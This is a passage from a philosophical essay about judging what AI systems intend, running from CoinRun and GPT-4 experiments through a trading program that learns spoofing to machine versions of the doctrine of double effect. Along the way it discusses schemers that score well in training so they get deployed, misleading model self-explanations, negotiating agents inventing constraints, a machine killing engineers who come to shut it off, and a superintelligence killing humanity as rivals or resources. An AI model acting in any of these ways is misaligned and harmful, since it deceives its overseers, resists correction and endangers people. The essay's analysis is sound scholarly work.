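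By this standard, "it wants to go right" was a good theory of the agent throughout, while "it wants the coin" was a good theory only until the coin moved. Dennett takes the same stance toward evolution, and Nanay (2006) quotes his claim that human intentionality derives from natural selection just as a robot's derives from its makers. If that is right, the policy, its training and its designers do not differ in kind. von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects that talk of Mother Nature's beliefs adds nothing, because she simply does what she "desires". This seems a good objection. Louis could run over his uncle by mistake because he had beliefs that could be false, and natural selection has no beliefs.

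*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay about how training shapes AI systems, also treats a "motivation" as a way to predict an AI's decisions and not as a claim about its mechanism. According to the essay, several very different motivations could produce equally high-scoring behavior:

- A *reward-seeker* wants the reward itself.
- A *schemer* wants something else in the long run, such as power, and scores well so that its developers will deploy it.
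- A *kludge* is a bundle of narrower motives and habits that happen to add up to a high score.

A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that these systems may behave identically in training and very differently afterward. CoinRun's researchers could settle such a question by moving the coin because the agent did not know they were testing it. A schemer that noticed the coin had moved might fetch it to make its developers think it liked coins.

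### A heart attack, a banana and a translation

*The Reasons that Agents Act* also tried the behavioral test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, in demonstrations published in 2024. The researchers guaranteed an outcome by adding a sentence to the prompt, then checked whether the meaning of the reply changed.

In one demonstration, a user who thinks they are having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. If the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 recommends aspirin unless they are allergic. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help.

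In another experiment, GPT-4 is instructed to make the user say "banana". Asked about breakfast, it hints at a long yellow fruit. If the user has already suggested a banana, it agrees and drops the hints. If the user has suggested an apple, it keeps hinting, so it intends "banana" and not "apple". When the researchers tell it that the user will say "banana" only after "monkey", it works toward "monkey" first and then moves on, so "monkey" is a means to "banana".

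The definition worked less well in the third case. A user asks GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, and it does. When the user adds that they already know how to make C-4, GPT-4 refuses. Since guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed the reply, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

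The researchers offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the French text described until the user named it. In that case the added sentence changed its beliefs, and until then, like Louis, it did not know what it was doing. Or it may have known all along, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case the sentence changed its priorities, and the researchers say it may have taught the user intentionally. That does not quite follow, because a translator who wants only to please a customer can know what the customer will learn without aiming at it. Under the *Model Penal Code*, that translator would be acting knowingly.

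The apple in the banana game is a control, showing that mentioning just any fruit doesn't change GPT-4's behavior. The translation needs a control too, so engineers could add a sentence that mentions C-4 without claiming any knowledge of it. If GPT-4 still refused, there would no longer be evidence that it meant to teach the user. To separate its beliefs from its priorities, they could ask it in a new conversation what the French text is about. If it recognized that the text involved an explosive, it probably recognized this while translating too.

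### How firmly language models hold a goal

The behavioral test works best on a system that reliably adapts to a changed situation, and language models often don't. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as:

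(actual score − random score) / (best score given its abilities − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing at random would give a tower of 15 cm on average, the model measures blocks well enough to reach 17 cm, and it builds a tower of 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 fell short of 1. They often measured blocks carefully when that was the whole task, but took fewer measurements when it was the first step of a larger one. A model like this may fail to change its plans when someone guarantees that its goal will be met because it isn't trying very hard, and the test would then miss its intention.

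A model can also pursue something that its task doesn't require. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with the key in 67.3% of runs. The model was somewhat drawn to the key even when it was no longer a means to the goal, but the prompt explained what keys were for, so the model may have been picking one up just in case.

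Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid showing the model's position and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted that map. Similar methods might help with the translation, where the question is whether the model had recognized an explosive.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. A mouse running through a maze toward some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for some may be indistinguishable from one wandering about. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. This resembles the closeness problem, and it is a fair criticism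 of anyone who wants to know *the* goal. But people who have to live with a system often need only a rough answer. The CoinRun agent will run past the coin whether it seeks "the right" or "unexplored ground to the right".

### Asking the model for its reasons

Unlike the CoinRun agent, language models can explain their answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these explanations help predict a model's other answers. They showed a second language model, the observer, a model's answer to one question and asked it to predict that model's answer to a slightly different one, with and without the model's explanation. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models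 have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every observer guessed wrong. In one example, a vehicle will kill four men if it goes straight on and four women if it swerves. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Its explanation had wrongly suggested that its choice depended on the difference between acting and not acting.

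Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested stated reasons more directly. When a small open model rejected a candidate answer because its profile lacked some fact, Rastogi added the fact and asked again. This changed the model's choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile in only one of three experiments. The strongest result was that the irrelevant sentence affected the choice more when added to the profile the model had criticized than to one it hadn't mentioned. This is a reason for caution about any test that changes a prompt and infers an intention from the new reply.

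A model can also give different replies to the same prompt on different runs, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should not treat a single run as definitive. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors.

### When the score and the policy come apart

If training and the policy it produces can have different aims, the same harm can play a different role in each. Langosco and colleagues found a harmless example in another game, where an agent earned points for opening chests and used up a key on each one. Training had twice as many chests as keys, but the test had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Keys were a means of raising the score, but the policy seems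 to have pursued them for their own sake.

A harm that doesn't raise the score could become an end in the same way. Suppose a company trains delivery robots in a simulated warehouse and scores them on parcels per hour. The quickest route always runs through a crowded loading dock, where the robots knock people over. The collisions don't raise the score, so they are a by-product. But a robot might learn to head for people, because in training that always led to quick deliveries, just as running right always led to coins. Such a robot would go out of its way to run into someone even in a real warehouse where the quickest route is empty. An inspector who read only the reward would find no mention of people.

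The reverse is also possible. Suppose an air force that wants to terrify the enemy rewards its targeting system for simulated civilian deaths. The simulated civilians all live beside factory chimneys, so the system learns to bomb chimneys, and it still bombs them in a town the enemy has evacuated. The air force has the terror bomber's intention, but the system it trained has the strategic bomber's. The simulation with the empty school would therefore clear the system of intending civilian deaths, but it would not clear the air force.

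Engineers should look at this system's policy to predict what it will do next, as long as nobody retrains it. If the air force keeps training it on the results of real raids, bombing the chimneys of empty towns will no longer score well, and later versions will learn to find where the people went. Retraining could likewise teach a video recommender that has no representation of habits to get around a reminder that breaks them, because videos that make people ignore the reminder will score better. This could happen even if no version of the recommender ever intended to form a habit.

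## A trading program that cancels its orders: wrongs that exist only if intended

Someone who poisons a river or bombs a school has done harm whatever they intended. We ask about their intention to decide how much to blame them, or to predict what they will do next. With some wrongs, though, we can't tell whether anything wrong has happened until we know the intention, because the same act is ordinary when done for another reason. One of these is spoofing, a form of cheating in financial markets that a trading program could learn without anyone teaching it.

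### A large order that nobody means to fill

Traders on an exchange can see one another's unfilled orders and use them to guess where the price is heading. A spoofer exploits this. Suppose a futures contract (an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now) is trading at $1,000:

1. The spoofer places a small, genuine order to buy ten contracts at $999.
2. She then places an order to sell 500 contracts at $1,001, hoping that nobody accepts it.
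3. Other traders see 500 contracts for sale, expect the price to fall and lower their own prices. One of them sells her ten contracts at $999.
4. She cancels the large order. The price returns to $1,000, and she is $10 better off.

She can then run the trick in reverse, with a large order to buy, and sell her ten contracts at $1,001.

In May 2026, Sidney Lebental, a New York trader, agreed to pay $200,000 to settle allegations that he had done this about 50 times in 2019. According to Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market* (2026), the false orders were mainly in one kind of Treasury bond futures, and his real positions were in related futures and Treasury securities. Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026) reports that he neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

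Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, a trader spoofs by placing an order to buy or sell while intending to cancel it before anyone fills it. Cancelling is not an offence in itself, and traders constantly withdraw orders when the market moves. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Provides Guidance on Disruptive Practices (with Mocek Comment)* calls the definition overbroad because traders probably cancel most of their orders. An honest seller could place and cancel the same 500-contract order at the same moments as a spoofer, and the price could fall by the same amount, but only the spoofer would have broken the law.

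In 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, explained how it interprets the definition of spoofing. A single order can count as a spoof, and so can an order that is partly filled, but cancelling an order in a good-faith attempt to trade is lawful. Recklessness is not enough, and a federal court quoted the CFTC on this point in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*.

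Spoofing seems to require direct intention, and not just knowledge as the *Model Penal Code* defines it. A firm that cancels 98 of every 100 orders is almost certain, whenever it places an order, that it will cancel that order. If this foresight counted as intending to cancel, as foreseeing the deaths counts as intending them for the owner of the insured aircraft, many honest traders would be spoofers.

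Ashton calls offences like this "why-crimes". His other examples include fraud, attempted crimes and predatory pricing, which Australian law defines by the aim of damaging a competitor or keeping one out of the market. Banning all very low prices would protect rivals at customers' expense. A ban on only those set with a certain purpose can still allow aggressive competition, but someone has to establish the purpose.

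### A crime with no criminal

Suppose a bank trains a program to make as much money as possible within certain risk limits. The program trains in a simulated market, where it learns that placing a large sell order and then withdrawing it makes contracts cheaper to buy. The bank then uses the program in the real market, where it spoofs thousands of times before anyone notices.

Regulators have dealt with spoofing by computer before. Finance Magnates describes the CFTC's case against Michael Coscia and his firm, Panther Energy Trading, which used an algorithm designed to place orders and quickly cancel them. That design was evidence of what Coscia wanted, whereas our bank's engineers wanted profits and had no particular view about cancelling orders.

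A 2025 article on the legal website Mondaq describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a small firm tells its trading agent to obey securities law but has accidentally trained it on a version of the US Code from before the ban. The article concludes that the people at the firm were negligent at worst. Prosecuting the firm would also be difficult, because a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees.

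The program can't be a defendant because it is not a legal person. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, use "AI crime" for cases in which a system does something that would make a natural person criminally liable. The phrase is only shorthand, since in law the program has committed no crime. Prosecutors therefore can't treat the bank as an accomplice, because an accomplice helps with somebody else's crime.

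Prosecutors have a few other tools, but none fits:

- *Innocent agency* makes a person responsible for what they do through someone who lacks legal capacity, such as an adult who sends a five-year-old to deliver drugs. But the adult must intend the result or know that it will happen.
- *Constructive liability* makes people who commit one crime answerable for further harm, even if they could not have foreseen it. A burglar who frightens a householder to death may be guilty of murder. The bank has committed no first crime.
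- *Lesser offences* often catch people who did not intend a harm. If the program had killed someone, prosecutors could consider reckless or negligent homicide. There is no reckless spoofing for them to fall back on.

Abbott and Sarch call an AI crime "hard" when no identifiable person is criminally at fault. In 2019 they thought almost all AI crimes would be traceable to someone. That may still be right for theft and killing, but it looks weakest for why-crimes, because a prosecutor must find a person who had one particular purpose.

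Enforcement still seems to target human traders and their firms. In one recent case, US authorities accused Wang, a fund founder, of manipulating more than 150 thinly traded securities. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Parallel DOJ and SEC Spoofing Actions* calls the evidence of intent and concealment "unusually candid". A program that has learned to spoof by trial and error may leave no such evidence, so investigators would have to work from its behavior.

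### Testing the cancelled order

The counterfactual test looks well suited to this, but the answer depends on which outcome we guarantee.

Suppose the program gains $10 from the dip in price, and there is a 2% chance that someone accepts the large order before it can cancel, which would cost it $200. Placing the order is worth 10 − 0.02 × 200 = $6, and not placing it is worth nothing. If we guarantee the dip, the program can buy cheaply and make the full $10 without the large order, so it intends the dip. If we guarantee only the cancellation, there is no dip unless the program places the order, so placing it is still worth more. Compared with not placing the order, the program therefore does not intend the cancellation, and intent to cancel is what the statute requires.

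We get a different answer if we compare the program's plan with placing the order and leaving it on the exchange. If the order stayed there, the price would recover, somebody would buy the 500 contracts, and the program would take a large loss. Ensuring that nobody fills the order avoids this loss, so by this comparison the program does intend that outcome. But an honest seller who withdraws an order after bad news also intends that nobody fills it. The statute applies to the trader's intent when placing the order. At that point, the honest seller plans to cancel if something changes, while the spoofer plans to cancel in any case.

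Ashton suggests asking whether the program would be "disappointed" if it did not get to cancel. He points out that a high cancellation rate does not prove spoofing and an average rate does not rule it out, since a program might spoof only in certain conditions. Engineers could test for this in a simulated market by filling every large order immediately. The honest seller would complete the sale it intended, while the spoofing program would lose $200 each time.

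But this would wrongly catch some honest traders. Industry groups told the CFTC that traders sometimes place a larger order than they need, to be sure of getting enough, and then cancel the rest. These traders would also be disappointed if the whole order were filled. A better experiment might hide the large orders from the other simulated traders but still let them be filled. The trader who wants to be sure of getting enough would still place them. So would the honest seller, who may even prefer hidden orders, because a visible order for 500 contracts pushes the price down before he has sold. The spoofer would gain nothing from a hidden order and would still face the 2% risk.

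Engineers would have to retrain the program with hidden orders, or at least tell it that its orders were hidden, because a program with only a learned habit would carry on as before. Even then, they would miss some spoofing. One of the CFTC's examples is flooding an exchange's systems with orders to delay other people's trades, which might work just as well if the orders were hidden.

### Should the law say that the program intended it?

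One proposal is to accept results like these as proof of intent. Abbott and Sarch sketch how a court could apply Bratman's account of intention to an AI system. They think this is possible in principle, though it would need difficult and expensive expert testimony. But they oppose convicting AI systems, partly because conviction requires some form of legal personality, which could lead to AI systems gradually gaining rights.

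The law can also treat intent functionally, without finding the program itself guilty. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that intent in law has never depended only on a person's inner mental state. Courts enforce contracts that a party privately meant as a joke, and they convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, based on factors such as its autonomy and its persistence in pursuing a goal, and attribute that conduct to the people responsible for it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, similarly propose using a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent when tracing fault among its developers, deployers and users.

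Gervais and Nay also ran 100 simulated negotiations between two AI agents over a software license. The agents regularly invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. This result makes it plausible that a program told only to make money would learn to mislead. It doesn't show what the people who deployed the program intended, and Gervais and Nay resist extending machine intent to criminal guilt.

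The main weakness of functional intent as a solution to the accomplice gap seems to be that, if nobody at the bank wanted to spoof, proof that the program's design led to spoofing does not change that. Its strength is that it lets someone identify the spoofing at all. As Ashton argues, a bank with a workable definition could correct its program before using it, and a regulator could stop one already in use. Neither has to decide whether anyone deserves punishment.

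### Should the law treat not looking as knowing?

A second proposal applies the doctrine of *wilful blindness* to the bank. Under this doctrine, a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact counts as knowing it. The *Model Penal Code* requires awareness of a high probability that the fact exists, and excuses a person who actually believes that it does not. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could infer guilty knowledge when a company could easily have tested an opaque system in a high-risk setting but declined to.

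Suppose a compliance officer reports that the program earns most of its money within a second of cancelling large orders, and her manager tells her to stop looking into it. It seems fair to treat the manager as if he or she knew the program was spoofing. Doing so also closes the accomplice gap, at least partly, because knowledge can be enough for innocent agency. Without such a rule, the bank would be safer from liability if it never tested its programs, since a test that found spoofing would give it that knowledge.

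But the doctrine does not cover a bank that never suspected anything. Failing to run a test because nobody thought of it is carelessness, and a court that treated it as knowledge would convict people of an intentional crime for being negligent. The doctrine will probably apply to more banks as evidence accumulates that trading programs learn to spoof, because managers will find it harder to claim that the possibility never occurred to them.

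### Should the offence leave out intention?

Legislators could instead ban a pattern of orders, whatever the reason for it. The same part of the Dodd-Frank Act already forbids traders to buy above the lowest price on offer or sell below the highest bid, and the CFTC does not require proof of any intent. A third ban, on disrupting trading while the market sets its closing price, requires at least recklessness. A spoofing ban with a different mental element, or none, would therefore not be unusual.

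A conduct rule might forbid cancelling an order for more than 100 contracts within a second of trading in the opposite direction. Engineers could build this into a program, and regulators could check compliance from trading records without establishing anyone's intent. But the rule would also catch honest traders who change their minds quickly, whom the intent requirement protects. A program that searches for profitable strategies could evade the rule by waiting 1.1 seconds, or by placing its false orders in one product and trading in another, as Lebental allegedly did. To cover the second method, the rule would have to list every pair of related products.

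Mondaq's article suggests that legislatures could keep their existing offences but require only negligence, or no fault at all. This is difficult for spoofing because the intent to cancel distinguishes a false order from a real one, as well as affecting how much the trader is to blame. If legislators simply removed that intent from the offence, they would ban ordinary cancellation. They could sensibly require less fault from the bank, but someone would still have to decide which of the program's orders were spoofs.

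Functional intent therefore works best alongside a separate duty on the people in charge. Abbott and Sarch propose that each AI system have a "Responsible Person", by default the supplier for a commercial product, and otherwise the owner, developer or user. This person would be liable for failing to supervise the system properly. A court would look at the program's behavior to decide whether it had spoofed, and at the bank's precautions to decide whether anyone was at fault. The duty would slow innovation somewhat and add paperwork, and Abbott and Sarch doubted in 2019 that hard AI crime was common enough to justify strict criminal liability. They also suggest a version with only civil liability, which would be a less burdensome place to start.

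### Why counting losses would miss it

A regulator that sorted harm from trading programs by outcome would record the same loss whether or not anyone was cheated. The person who sold ten contracts at $999 lost $10, and would have lost the same $10 if the large order had come from an honest seller who then changed his mind. Only the first case is cheating, because the program placed the large order intending to cancel it.

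Classifying the *loss* as an end, a means or a by-product does not help much either. The loss is a by-product, because the spoofing program would place the same order even if the exchange refunded the seller's $10. The program's means is other people's mistaken belief that someone wants to sell 500 contracts. Deception and manipulation are wrong partly because of how the agent uses what people believe or want, and a list of financial or physical injuries leaves that out.

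The case is less clear for a program that doesn't represent what other traders believe. Like a video recommender that doesn't represent habits, it may have learned only that a large sell order tends to lower the price. It would then be aiming to lower the price, not to mislead anyone. The CFTC declined to add a requirement of manipulative intent to the statute, although some in the industry had asked it to require an intent to mislead. This makes the ban on spoofing easier to apply to machines than most bans on deceit, because a regulator can ask whether the program ever intended to sell without first asking whether it understood that anyone was watching.

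## A machine built to obey the doctrine of double effect

Engineers who know what a system intends still have to decide which intentions to allow. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) proposes using the doctrine to decide. It expresses the doctrine in formal logic so that a computer can prove whether an action complies with it. Engineers could then build a machine that obeys the doctrine, or add a checking layer to an existing machine.

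### The doctrine as four clauses

Their logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, can describe events and their effects, and also what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. Engineers supply a utility function, which gives effects numbers. Effects with positive numbers are good and effects with negative numbers are bad. An action complies with the doctrine if it passes four clauses, which roughly follow Mangan's four conditions:

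- The agent's rules do not forbid the action.
- The good effects outweigh the bad ones by more than a set amount (the balance clause).
- The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones (the intention clause).
- No bad effect is a means to a good one (the means clause).

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also wanted a fifth clause, under which an agent whose action has bad effects must wish that it didn't have to act. They left it out because it requires counterfactual reasoning that is hard to compute.

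To decide whether a bad effect is a means, the program deletes the people and objects involved in it and checks whether the good effect still follows. If it does, the bad effect is only a side effect.

They tried this on two trolley cases. In both, a trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch it to a side track where a third person is standing. In the other, the agent can push a third person in front of it. Each death had a utility of −1, and the good had to outweigh the bad by more than 0.5, so an action that saved two people and killed one met the threshold. A theorem prover took about a second to find that switching passed all four clauses and that pushing failed only the means clause.

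The researchers gave the prover the premise that the agent ought to save the two people, and it deduced that the agent intended to. Engineers would need similar information about any real system. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagined two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid hitting a person. If one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, only the other complies with the doctrine. The two researchers thought it impossible to verify a complete black box, and pointed out that asking such a system what it intends means relying on its honesty.

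Pushing passed the intention clause because the agent's only intention was to save the two people. Only the means clause could then rule it out, and that clause has a gap. If the fat man were not in the mouth of the cave, the potholers could walk out, so by this test his death is not a means to their escape. The same is true of anyone who is merely in an agent's way. A machine that killed the engineers coming to switch it off would pass the means clause, because it would also have kept running if they had never existed. The intention clause would stop the machine only if someone knew that it intended their deaths.

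### Because of a harm, but not in order to cause it

If the side track loops back to the main track, the trolley will return and kill the people there unless it hits the man on the loop. Hitting him is therefore a means of saving them, so double effect seems to forbid turning the trolley. Many philosophers still think turning it is permissible. Frances Kamm explained this with a *doctrine of triple effect*, which distinguishes acting *in order to* bring about a harm from acting *because* the harm will occur.

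Kamm describes a host who throws a party to have fun. The host wouldn't throw it if that meant cleaning up alone, but expects the guests to feel indebted and help. The host therefore acts partly because the guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. Kamm thinks that someone who turns the trolley onto the loop likewise acts because the trolley will hit the man, but not in order to hit him.

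Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect*, finds the distinction plausible for the party, where the guests' sense of debt only removes an obstacle to the host's fun, but not for the trolley. To treat the trolley the same way, Kamm has to suppose that the person at the switch aims to stop it from hitting the five *from the front*, and that its return from behind is a separate problem. Liao replies that anyone would want to stop it from hitting them from either direction.

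The test that guarantees an outcome supports Liao. Suppose the fun is worth 10, the mess is worth -15 and the guests' help cancels the mess, so the party is worth 10 and staying in is worth nothing. If we guarantee that the guests feel indebted, staying in is still worth nothing, so the host still has reason to throw the party and does not intend their sense of debt. But if we guarantee that the trolley hits the man, it stops anyway, so nobody has a reason to pull the lever. Whoever pulls it without that guarantee therefore intends the hit.

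Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their system covers triple effect, which they describe as allowing harm as a means if the agent does not explicitly intend it. They did not test a loop case. If moving from double to triple effect amounts to dropping the means clause, their program would also permit the push, which failed only that clause, even though triple effect is supposed to forbid it.

Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* models the loop version of the trolley problem with programs that look ahead to the consequences of each choice. Under double effect the agent may not turn the trolley, but under triple effect it may. If the loop is empty and the agent would have to shove a man onto it, even triple effect forbids this, because the shove's only purpose is to get him hit.

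Triple effect seems risky to build into a machine. Suppose the system at the chemical plant normally keeps its waste out of the river because safety inspectors in the town would close the plant after a spill. This time it expects the spill to kill the inspectors, so it opens the valve. Its aim is to empty its tank, but it acts because the inspectors will die, much as Kamm's host relies on the guests. Only the requirement of a proportionate good would clearly condemn opening the valve.

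### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that they programmed with another version of the doctrine. When a fire broke out at night, the house had to turn on the lights so that people could see their way out. The researchers had given the lights a utility of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a utility of 10. The total was positive, but turning on the lights meant using a bad effect as a means to a good one, so the house did not attempt an evacuation.

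Dennis and Fisher had not expected this, and they think many people who approved the rules would have missed it too. They are inclined to treat electricity use as a consequence of having the lights on, and therefore as a side effect. That repair works, but only by redescribing the means, which is how the closeness problem arises. It may be better to apply the means clause only to serious harms, since defenders of the doctrine are worried about deaths, not the cost of electricity.

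Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) report in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* that the same logic has been used to model several versions of double effect, as well as weakness of will and virtue ethics. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) builds on a method by Felix Lindner and others for checking whole plans against moral principles, including double effect.

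Language models reach similar verdicts without any explicit clauses. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven of the eight models would pull the lever in the standard trolley case, while six refused to push someone off a footbridge and only Gemini would push. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams et al., 2026) gave ten small models 90 dilemmas, and nine put avoiding direct personal harm above reducing total harm. Even with explicit priorities, the models did better on rules such as not killing than on comparing amounts of harm. They therefore seem weakest at judging proportion, which the doctrine relies on to limit side effects.

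### A telescope worth four million lives

Suppose an AI system has the goal of building the largest possible telescope, and fumes from its smelters will kill four million people. The deaths do not help it build the telescope. Whether the plan satisfies the clauses depends on whose utility function the program uses, a question that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set aside.

| Who sets the values | Killing people on purpose | Killing people with the fumes |
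|---|---|---|
| People set all of them | fails the intention clause | fails the balance clause |
| People list death as a harm, but the system decides what the telescope is worth | fails the intention clause | passes |
| The system sets all of them | passes | passes |

In the middle row, the smelting kills four million people. Suppose each death counts as −1 and the system values the telescope at 5 million. The balance is then 1 million, far above the threshold of 0.5. No rule forbids smelting, the system does not intend the deaths, and it could build the telescope just as well if nobody lived downwind, so it passes every clause.

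The ban on intended harm still constrains this system. However much it values the telescope, it may not kill even one person on purpose. But the ban covers only effects that are counted as harms. In the bottom row, deaths have a utility of zero, so they are not bad effects and the clauses do not protect anyone.

The fifth clause would probably not help, because it applies only to actions with bad effects and the bottom row has none. The system in the middle row might pass, because it would score four million more points if nobody died.

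Human values do not determine what counts as proportionate either. With the numbers from the trolley cases, the program would let a machine kill a million people as a side effect of saving a million and one, though most people would want a much better reason.

### Would a stricter morality be safer?

Engineers could try to give the system a more demanding morality. Deontological theories, on which some acts are wrong even if they have the best results, look promising because many include strong rules against harm. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on answers revised to fit a deontological code that forbids treating people merely as instruments. Training it on examples about only harassment or only illegal acts also made it safer on other topics. The researchers did not test its verdicts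 on double effect.

D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that a machine could follow such a theory faithfully and still be dangerous. The paper examines three kinds of deontology in detail:

- *Moderate* deontology gives much more weight to avoiding harm than to providing benefits. Every new life contains suffering, so unless its pleasures are far greater, having children is wrong. A powerful AI might act to stop people from having them.
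- *Contractualist* deontology forbids imposing serious harm without consent. Nobody can consent to being born, so it can lead to the same conclusion.
- *Non-aggregative* deontology denies that more deaths are worse than fewer. Some versions would choose between human extinction and the loss of half the population by tossing a weighted coin, which gives extinction one chance in three.

D'Alessandro also briefly discusses libertarian deontology, but not double effect. The doctrine would rule out some of these dangers. For example, an AI that killed people before they could have children would intend their deaths. But an AI that persuaded people to stop having children might satisfy every clause of the doctrine, and D'Alessandro thinks it might need to convince only a small group of leaders.

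Adding an absolute rule such as "never kill people" does not easily solve the problem. Almost every act has some chance of killing someone, so a machine that could take no such chance could do almost nothing. If the rule applies only above a certain probability, it gives no guidance when every option exceeds that probability, even if one option would kill a thousand people and another would kill everyone. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's system avoids this difficulty only because it cannot represent uncertainty.

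D'Alessandro concludes that safety should come before morality when the risk of catastrophe is high enough, partly because we could not reverse a mistake that led to extinction. The argument shows that engineers can't assume a machine is safe just because its moral theory is strongly opposed to harm, though it doesn't show that double effect would make a machine dangerous.

### Rules for an agent without rights or duties

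D'Alessandro assumes that engineers can give a machine the moral rules they choose. The philosopher Linda Eggert asks whether the rules that govern harm by people should also apply to machines, mainly self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Those rules usually rest on rights and duties. If one person has a right not to be killed, other people have a duty not to kill them, but these machines have neither rights nor duties in the usual sense.

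Eggert rejects the view that the victims of these machines are merely unlucky, like people struck by lightning. She also thinks it is not enough to program a machine to act as if it had duties, because it would not recognize moral reasons as such. She argues that the rules for people do not apply unchanged to machines. A driver may put her own life before the lives of strangers, but a government that regulates self-driving cars may have to treat everyone's life as equally important. A weapon that kills a civilian does not have the excuse that a terrified soldier may have.

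Eggert also raises the opposite worry, that some rules might be too lenient for machines. Using someone as a means may be wrong partly because of what it shows about the character of the person who does it. If a robot has no moral character, this reason doesn't apply, and the robot might be permitted to push a man off the footbridge. Eggert suggests that engineers could avoid this by basing the rules on the victims' rights, for example by programming weapons never to kill civilians.

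This seems the better basis for a machine's version of double effect too. Whatever the machine owes anyone, engineers have another reason to keep the ban on using harm as a means. A machine that can use people's deaths to achieve its goal has an incentive to get around the safeguards that protect them.

### Filters on the smelters

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's clauses apply to each action on its own, so they do not require the system to look for a way to build its telescope with fewer deaths. Walzer requires soldiers to look for less deadly methods, even at some risk to themselves. The strategic bomber might have to fly lower to aim better, even though that would make her easier to shoot down. Liao's statement of double effect partly meets Walzer's demand, because it requires that there be no better way to achieve the good.

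Engineers could add a clause that rejects any plan if another plan would kill fewer people and still achieve at least nine-tenths of the good. Suppose filters would cut the deaths from four million to two thousand and make the telescope 3% smaller. The system would have to install them, however highly it valued the telescope. Nobody would need to decide how many lives a telescope is worth, so the clause works even if the system measures the good by its own standards, as long as it counts deaths as harm.

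The clause would still permit the remaining two thousand deaths if the system could prevent them only by giving up the telescope. To forbid those deaths, engineers need a human standard of proportion or a higher limit on what the system must sacrifice. A machine has no life to protect, so engineers can reasonably require more of it than Walzer requires of soldiers. But if they set no limit, the system must always choose the plan that kills the fewest people, which will often be to do nothing. That may be acceptable for a telescope, but an automated ambulance dispatcher that followed the same rule, and counted only the deaths it caused, would never send an ambulance, because any trip might kill someone.

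## An AI that kills people as rivals, as raw material or as hostages

The system that builds the telescope kills four million people with its fumes and gains nothing from their deaths. A more capable system might gain something from killing people. *But why would the AI kill us?*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives two reasons why a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) that is indifferent to people would kill everyone.

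One reason an AI might kill people is that they and their surroundings are useful to it. Living things store energy, and Soares recalls from a calculation made years earlier that burning those in a square meter yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight from the same area. There is far more energy elsewhere, but the AI can take both, so it will harvest living things as long as they yield more energy than it uses to collect them. Even if it doesn't harvest them, it may build machines around the sun to capture the light, and then the Earth will freeze.

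The other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill people than to watch them all closely enough to stop every attempt.

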